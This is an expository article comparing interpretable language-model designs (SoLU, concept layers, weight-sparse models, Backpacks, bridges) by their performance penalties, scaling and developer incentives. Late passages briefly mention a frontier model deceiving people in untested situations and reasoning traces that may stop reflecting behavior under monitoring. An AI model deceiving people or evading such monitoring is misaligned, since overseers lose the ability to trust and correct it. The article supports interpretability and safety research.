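Readability and performance can also change independently, or improve together. Compressing the unnamed concepts left the concept model's predictions unchanged but made them harder to explain. Adding zero weights to weight-sparse models improved both the loss and the circuits, but required more compute.

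A high penalty does not prove that a model is readable either. The Prototype Transformer predicts clearly worse than an ordinary model and still contains unmodified MLPs, while CRATE's neurons were only slightly easier to describe despite a gap of about 0.3 nats. A low penalty is a reason to look for an uninterpreted channel and measure what passes through it. Developers have measured this only for the concept layer, using its share of each score, and for some Backpack variants.

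### Readability also changes with scale

A constant penalty is less attractive if the model becomes harder to read as it grows. SoLU is the clearest example, because its gain in readable neurons shrank sharply at 50 billion parameters although its penalty stayed near zero. Elhage and colleagues also note that readable neurons would not be enough to understand a model. A model like GPT-3 has millions of neurons, and even a complete list of their meanings would not explain how the model works as a whole.

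With weight sparsity, adding zero weights improved readability, but adding nonzero weights eventually reduced it. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI expect circuits for complex behavior in stronger models to be very large, even under optimistic assumptions. Under pessimistic ones, such models may do some tasks in ways that can't be described briefly.

The most favorable evidence comes from the small concept models, whose readability scores all improved with compute. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and training text. Compute alone explained 49–75% of the variation between runs, depending on the measure and model family, while formulas that treat size and text separately explained 62–94%.

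Larger models also detected concepts more accurately, perhaps because wider vectors have more room for them. Increasing model size improves detection and separation, while adding training text improves the match with names, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose which kind of readability to favor.

These results are compatible with the decline in SoLU because they measure something different. The concept layer performs its assigned task better in larger models, but the results don't show whether the transformer beneath it becomes easier or harder to understand. The results also depend on which score is used. When Ismail and colleagues measured how well the model ranked passages containing a concept above those without it, detection was about the same at every model size.

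### Whether readability has to cost something

The argument that some performance penalty is unavoidable starts from ordinary training. Developers use as much compute as they can afford to lower the loss, and training adjusts every neuron to do so. If the trained model still packs several concepts into one neuron, the benefit of sharing presumably outweighs the interference it causes. Preventing this sharing in a model of the same size and design removes an option that training used, so performance should fall.

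A designer could separate the concepts by adding neurons, but this makes the model larger, and there may be no size at which every concept has its own neuron. Each finer distinction reduces the loss slightly, and these reductions add up across millions of distinctions, so a larger model will always have more concepts to fit into its neurons. The neuron splitting that Elhage and colleagues observed is consistent with this explanation.

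Researchers searching for readable designs keep those that score well on readability and perform almost as well as ordinary models. If the scores are weak, this favors models whose important computation the scores miss. Such a model could be worse than one that nobody claims is readable, because people would trust an explanation that leaves out what matters. SoLU's hidden features show how this could happen, although the researchers found and reported that problem themselves.

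The opposing view is that ordinary models are opaque because standard training doesn't require readable representations. Guide Labs argues that the absence of such representations is therefore little evidence of what is possible, and concludes that opacity "is not a law of nature". Elhage and colleagues made a similar argument in 2022 and urged researchers to find readable designs before developers commit to training runs that last months or years.

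The SoLU model is a weaker example than it looks, because it regained its performance by letting overlapping features back in. The concept layer has a similar problem, since its head still receives everything the transformer computes. Jermyn and colleagues give a clearer example of readability without a performance penalty, but only in toy networks with more neurons than features and a loss that does not reward mixing features the way language modeling does.

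Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each side holds fixed and how much readability it requires. Limiting each neuron to one meaning almost certainly lowers performance if the number of neurons stays the same and there are far more useful features than neurons. This argument is much weaker when compute is held equal instead, because a sparse or modular network can have many more neurons without doing proportionally more arithmetic. It also applies less to designs that need only a traceable path to the output, as the small penalty for the Backpack's weighted sum suggests.

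Developers could test the two views by closing the uninterpreted channel and training models of several sizes. If the penalty is unavoidable, the compute multiplier should rise as models grow. If it is an artifact of training, better objectives should keep the multiplier down. SoLU without LayerNorm comes closest to this test. Its penalty rose with size, but the experiment used only one activation function and no training objective that rewarded readable features. Madsen and colleagues report results for a concept layer without a remainder at only one size, about 1.5 billion parameters.

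## What the penalty means for the largest models

A performance penalty would cost most in frontier models, the most capable of their time, because their developers compete partly by using more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organization that tracks the industry, the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, a compute multiplier converts into a delay, which is the time that compute takes to grow by the same factor. For a multiplier of *m*:

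delay in years = ln(m) / ln(5)

The table applies this to multipliers from earlier sections, assuming those measured on small models would also hold for frontier models. The last column uses growth of 4 and 6 times a year, the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval.

| Design | Compute multiplier | Delay at 5× a year | Delay at 4× to 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept layer in Steerling-8B, overhead only | 1.04 | 9 days | 8–11 days |
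| SoLU without LayerNorm | 1.4–2 | 2.5–5 months | 2–6 months |
| CRATE-α | 5–13 | 1.0–1.6 years | 0.9–1.9 years |
| Weight sparsity, low estimate | 100 | 2.9 years | 2.6–3.3 years |
| Weight sparsity, high estimate | 1,000 | 4.3 years | 3.9–5.0 years |

The first row covers only the concept layer's extra arithmetic. The layer may also make the model's predictions worse, but nobody has measured by how much at this size.

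Even with a delay of 2.9 years, a sparse model would be stronger than a frontier model from 2.9 years ago, because its developers could use today's training methods. It would match an ordinary model trained today with a hundredth of its compute. But the delay would be permanent, because ordinary models would keep growing too.

The delay would also lengthen if growth slowed. Epoch AI notes that the top developers may capture a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on how fast the industry makes chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If frontier training compute grew at that rate, the delays for weight sparsity would be 5.0 and 7.5 years.

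The multiplier of 100 to 1,000 for weight sparsity applies to every use of the model as well as to training. Growth in spending doesn't help with the cost of use, because a company pays for every answer. Cheaper chips help, but slowly. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, it would take about 11.5 years for an answer from a sparse model to cost what an answer from an equally capable dense model costs today if the multiplier is 100, and about 17 years if it is 1,000.

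### How far the tests are from the frontier

Only three models built to be readable have more than a billion parameters: SoLU with 50 billion, Steerling-8B with 8.4 billion and Monet with 4.1 billion. Developers rarely publish the size of their largest models, so training compute is a better way to compare scale. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 flops. This is about 6,600 times the compute used to train Steerling-8B, a gap equal to about five and a half years of growth in training compute at the current rate.

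The controlled comparisons are much further from the scale of the largest models. The scaling study by Madsen and colleagues stopped at about 3 × 10^20 flops, 1.7 million times less than Grok 4. In the worked example from the discussion of measurement, the loss gap stayed constant and the multiplier rose from 2 to 12 as compute increased a million-fold. That rise would lengthen the delay from about five months to a year and a half.

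### Bridges between a sparse model and a dense one

A readable model can be useful even if nobody deploys it. Because dense models take much less compute to run, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside a finished dense model and connected the two with bridges, small networks that translate each model's activity into the other's.

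A bridge sits before each attention layer and each MLP. Its encoder predicts the sparse model's residual stream by multiplying the dense model's residual stream by a matrix and keeping only the largest values. Its decoder is a matrix that maps the sparse model's residual stream back to the dense model's. A bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that its middle units belong to a working model instead of existing only to reconstruct activity.

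Three extra objectives accompany the sparse model's usual next-token loss:

1. The bridges should translate accurately. Training penalizes the squared error between the translated and the actual activity in both directions.
2. The sparse model should be able to finish the dense model's work. The dense model runs up to some layer, the bridge translates, and the sparse model's remaining layers complete the prediction. Training pushes the result towards the dense model's own prediction.
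3. The dense model should be able to finish the sparse model's work in the same way.

If each model has eight attention and MLP layers, there are 256 ways to build a hybrid by taking each layer from one model or the other. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on all of them, but they use only the hybrids that switch from one model to the other once.

To change the dense model's behavior through the bridge, they follow these steps:

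1. Prune the sparse model to find its circuit for a task, and pick by hand a channel that matters to the circuit and seems to stand for something recognizable.
2. Run the sparse model on the actual prompt and on a counterfactual one, and subtract the first activation of the channel from the second at every token.
3. Multiply the difference by the channel's row in the bridge. This gives a list of changes, one for each number in the dense model's stream, which the researchers rescale because the two models' activations differ in size.
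4. Multiply the changes by a steering strength between 0 and 1, add them to the dense model's activity and see how its prediction moves.

Suppose the channel's value is 2 inside a double-quoted string and −2 inside a single-quoted one, so going from double to single quotes changes it by −4. If the bridge's row for this channel starts 0.5, −0.1, 0.3, the changes to the dense model at full strength start −2.0, 0.4, −1.2. At half strength they are half as large.

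Gao and colleagues tried this on two tasks with a four-layer dense model and a separate four-layer sparse partner for each task. In the first task, the prompt contained a double-quoted string, and they steered the channel that records the quote type towards its single-quote value. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

The second task depends on how a line of Python starts. A colon should follow "while True", and a new line should follow "return True". In the sparse model, one channel is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", all of which should end in a colon. The researchers gave the dense model code ending in "return True" and steered this channel towards its value for "while True". The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply. They call this a partial edit, which suggests that the dense model also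 stores the information somewhere the channel doesn't capture.

Both results show that a direction found in the sparse model affects the dense model in the expected way, but not that the dense model computes the answer through the same steps. Gao and colleagues offer weak evidence of similarity. The same tokens are hard for both kinds of model, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models that started from different random weights. But the same tokens could be hard for two models that work very differently inside. The researchers also chose the channels by hand and call the work preliminary.

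A bridge avoids the extra compute of deploying a sparse model, but the sparse model still has to be trained. To imitate the dense model's computation, it needs roughly the same capability, which takes 100 to 1,000 times the compute. Gao and colleagues conclude that their method can neither fully explain a frontier model nor produce a readable one from scratch.

### OpenAI's two smaller targets

One proposal that needs less compute is to build a series of readable models up to the capability of GPT-3. If sparse and dense models of every size solve common problems with the same kinds of circuit, researchers could learn the patterns in the readable models and then know what to look for in frontier models. With bridges to dense models of similar capability, the series could also help researchers study superposition.

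Even a sparse model that only matched GPT-3 would take a lot of compute to train. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which at six flops per parameter per token comes to about 3 × 10^23 flops. A sparse model of equal capability would take 3 × 10^25 flops with a multiplier of 100, or 3 × 10^26 with a multiplier of 1,000, which is about 60% of the estimate for Grok 4. Better training methods would reduce this. If the roughly 20-fold saving that Chen and colleagues found against a smaller version of GPT-3 also applied here, the range would be about 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 flops, or 0.3% to 3% of the Grok 4 estimate. A large developer could afford that, but most academic groups could not.

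The other proposal is to explain only part of a frontier model. Developers could train a bridged sparse model only on text related to one important behavior, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. Gao and colleagues think the result could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, but they have not tested this. Researchers would have to know in advance which text brings out the behavior. The sparse model would not be trained on situations nobody thought to include, and the frontier model might deceive people in those situations.

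### Borrowing an edit from a small Backpack

Backpacks offer a simpler way to use a small readable model to improve a large one. Hewitt and colleagues tried this in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, where they specified each desired change with one short example, such as a sentence naming the capital of Mauritius. For each example, they adjusted about ten of a Backpack's sense vectors. They limited how much the edited model could differ from the original and tested it on longer, more varied text.

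The Backpack was 35 times smaller than GPT-J, the transformer they wanted to improve. They left GPT-J's weights alone and corrected its scores for each candidate token:

new score = GPT-J's score + (edited Backpack's score − original Backpack's score)

If the edit raises the small model's score for "Port" by 1.5 after "The capital of Mauritius is", GPT-J's score for "Port" also goes up by 1.5, which makes the word about 4.5 times as likely relative to words the edit doesn't affect. Where the edit changes nothing, GPT-J predicts as before. In one setting, changing GPT-J's scores this way improved it by 4.1%, compared with 1.0% for editing GPT-J directly.

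The Backpack adds little computation, since it has only about 3% as many parameters as GPT-J. A person can easily see which altered senses produced the correction. But GPT-J's own reasons for its predictions stay hidden, so inspecting the Backpack would not reveal whether GPT-J had already learned something false. The two models also need the same vocabulary, so that their scores refer to the same tokens.

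### A readable model as an answer key

Korznikov and colleagues use a readable model to test the tools that researchers apply to ordinary models. Nobody knows the correct list of features in an ordinary model, so researchers can't directly check what a sparse autoencoder finds. In their TopK model, the output of each MLP is a sum of eight vectors, one for each active neuron, so the correct features are known.

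The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the middle layer's MLP output from the output itself, and a transcoder to predict that output from the MLP's input. Like the layer itself, each tool had 8,192 units, of which eight could be active. For every true neuron, the researchers then found the closest match among each tool's vectors and measured how well the two lined up, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Random directions would score about 0.24.

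The transcoder averaged 0.71 and the autoencoder 0.47. The transcoder's reconstruction error was also 3.8 times lower. The ranking stayed the same when the team changed the number of active units or used other variants of the two tools.

The test probably overstates how well the transcoder works, because the transcoder's design is almost identical to that of the sparse MLP it was imitating. An ordinary MLP doesn't limit how many neurons are active, so the transcoder's advantage could be smaller there. The autoencoder's low score is more informative, because it recovered the neurons poorly even with the right number of units and the right level of sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model.

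### Paying nothing

The strongest competitors to readable architectures are tools that explain ordinary models after training, because they don't affect the models' performance. Two results from 2026 make these tools look better than they did when most readable designs appeared.

The first concerns plain neurons. Most researchers had assumed that circuits made of ordinary neurons would be too large to study, which was a main reason to train sparse autoencoders or to change the architecture. Arora and colleagues found that the assumption rested on two choices in how people had looked for the circuits:

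- Earlier comparisons used the numbers that an MLP adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the neurons in the middle of the MLP, and circuits became about 100 times smaller.
- The usual way to estimate a neuron's influence takes several backward passes through the model, ten in their setup, and gives noisy results in deep models. They switched to a method that takes one pass and replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation. This closed the rest of the gap to sparse autoencoders.

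The researchers studied Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model from Meta with about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position. In one task, the model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely, and freezing those neurons at their average values removed nearly all of it. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. The researchers found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step from city to state and could change the answer by steering them.

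This weakens one argument for a readable architecture, that without one there are too many parts to examine. But each neuron on the short list may still have several meanings. The method also treats the attention weights as fixed when it traces influence, so it doesn't explain why a head attends to particular tokens. The main benchmark consists of short sentences built from four templates, so it tests behavior very different from what worries safety researchers.

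The second result is a method, inspired by the weight-sparse models, that Yan and colleagues use to split a finished model's weight matrices into sparse factors. They also split the matrices into dense factors that reproduce the weights exactly, and found that the smaller circuits came from the sparse connections, not from the splitting alone. One version of the method needs only the weights and no text, so a developer could apply it to many checkpoints from one training run and follow how a circuit forms. That would be impractical with tools that need their own training each time.

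Yan and colleagues aim to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models instead of training sparse ones, which is also the goal of one of the two approaches OpenAI named in 2025. Weight-sparse models have already helped by giving researchers reason to believe that sparse connections were worth looking for.

### The objection to post-hoc explanations

Guide Labs argues that these tools are unreliable, however little compute they use. Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful explanation. It must predict, within some tolerance, what happens when someone changes the model. The change must also leave the model in a state that training prepared it for, because otherwise the response shows only how the model reacts to unfamiliar conditions. They argue that ordinary training optimizes only for prediction, so it gives no reason to expect either condition to hold.

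They go through the common tools in turn:

- A successful probe proves that information about a concept is present in the model's activity, but the model may never use it.
- Other tools measure how much a word matters by replacing it with a blank. An ordinary model has not seen such blanks in training, so its reaction may say little about the word.
- Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features. Madsen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which random versions did as well as trained ones on two standard tests.
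- A reasoning model's written explanation can be plausible and still have nothing to do with how it reached the answer.

Even if every explanation were faithful, it would still depend on which model training happened to produce, because two models with the same accuracy can work differently inside. To address this, Guide Labs fixes the concept list in advance, so that explanations of different models use the same terms.

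The objection shows that post-hoc explanations aren't guaranteed to be correct, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. It is strongest against tools that build a separate description of the model. It is weaker against neuron circuits, because the neurons are part of the model's own computation and Arora and colleagues tested the circuits by intervening on the original model. They make a similar objection to sparse autoencoders, whose reconstruction errors nobody can interpret.

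Readable architectures can fail the same two conditions. Drori found circuits in weight-sparse models that the full models did not use. Steerling-8B also failed the second condition until mid-training prepared it for added concept vectors. Building readability into a model makes some explanations exact, such as a concept's direct contribution to a score, but researchers still have to test the others.

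### What developers stand to gain

When OpenAI announced its sparse models in November 2025, it acknowledged that dense models are "fundamentally more efficient to deploy" and presented two ways forward. The first is to extract circuits from dense models, and the second is to develop more efficient ways to train for readability, which "might be easier to put in production". Both aim to avoid most of the performance penalty rather than release a much weaker product because people can understand it.

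OpenAI also gets some readability without a penalty, because reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The company finds these steps informative about behavior such as deception, but warns that relying on them completely would be brittle because they may not stay informative. Still, it says that monitoring them is immediately useful, and that reverse-engineering a model's computations has so far been less useful. A company with that view has little reason to accept a large penalty now, although it has good reason to fund research in case the written steps stop being informative.

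Incentives also discourage developers from adopting a readable design with a large penalty. A developer that adopted one would bear the whole penalty, in compute and lost customers, while a competitor that didn't would gain a lead equal to the delays in the first table. The benefits, such as earlier warning of unsafe behavior, would go partly to the public and would not appear in benchmark scores. Training costs for frontier models are already rising by about 3.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI, so developers have little room for a design that multiplies them again.

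An overhead of a few percent, or nine days of delay, would not stop a company that wanted named concepts in its model. The larger obstacles would be uncertainty over whether the prediction loss is as small as the overhead and the work of labeling more than a trillion tokens of training text with concepts. A large developer could resolve the uncertainty about prediction loss by training two models far smaller than its flagship.

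Guide Labs has the opposite incentive, since its business depends on readable models having only a small performance penalty. Madsen and colleagues say people commonly assume that interpretability is "a tax on capability", and they present their results as a challenge to that assumption.

Customers and regulators could make a small penalty acceptable. If a bank or a hospital could use only models whose outputs it could trace, it would have to reject an ordinary model whatever its benchmark scores, and it might accept a penalty equivalent to a few months of progress. A buyer seems less likely to accept a penalty of three or four years. Designs with penalties that large are more likely to stay in research, where a model can be useful without competing with commercial products.
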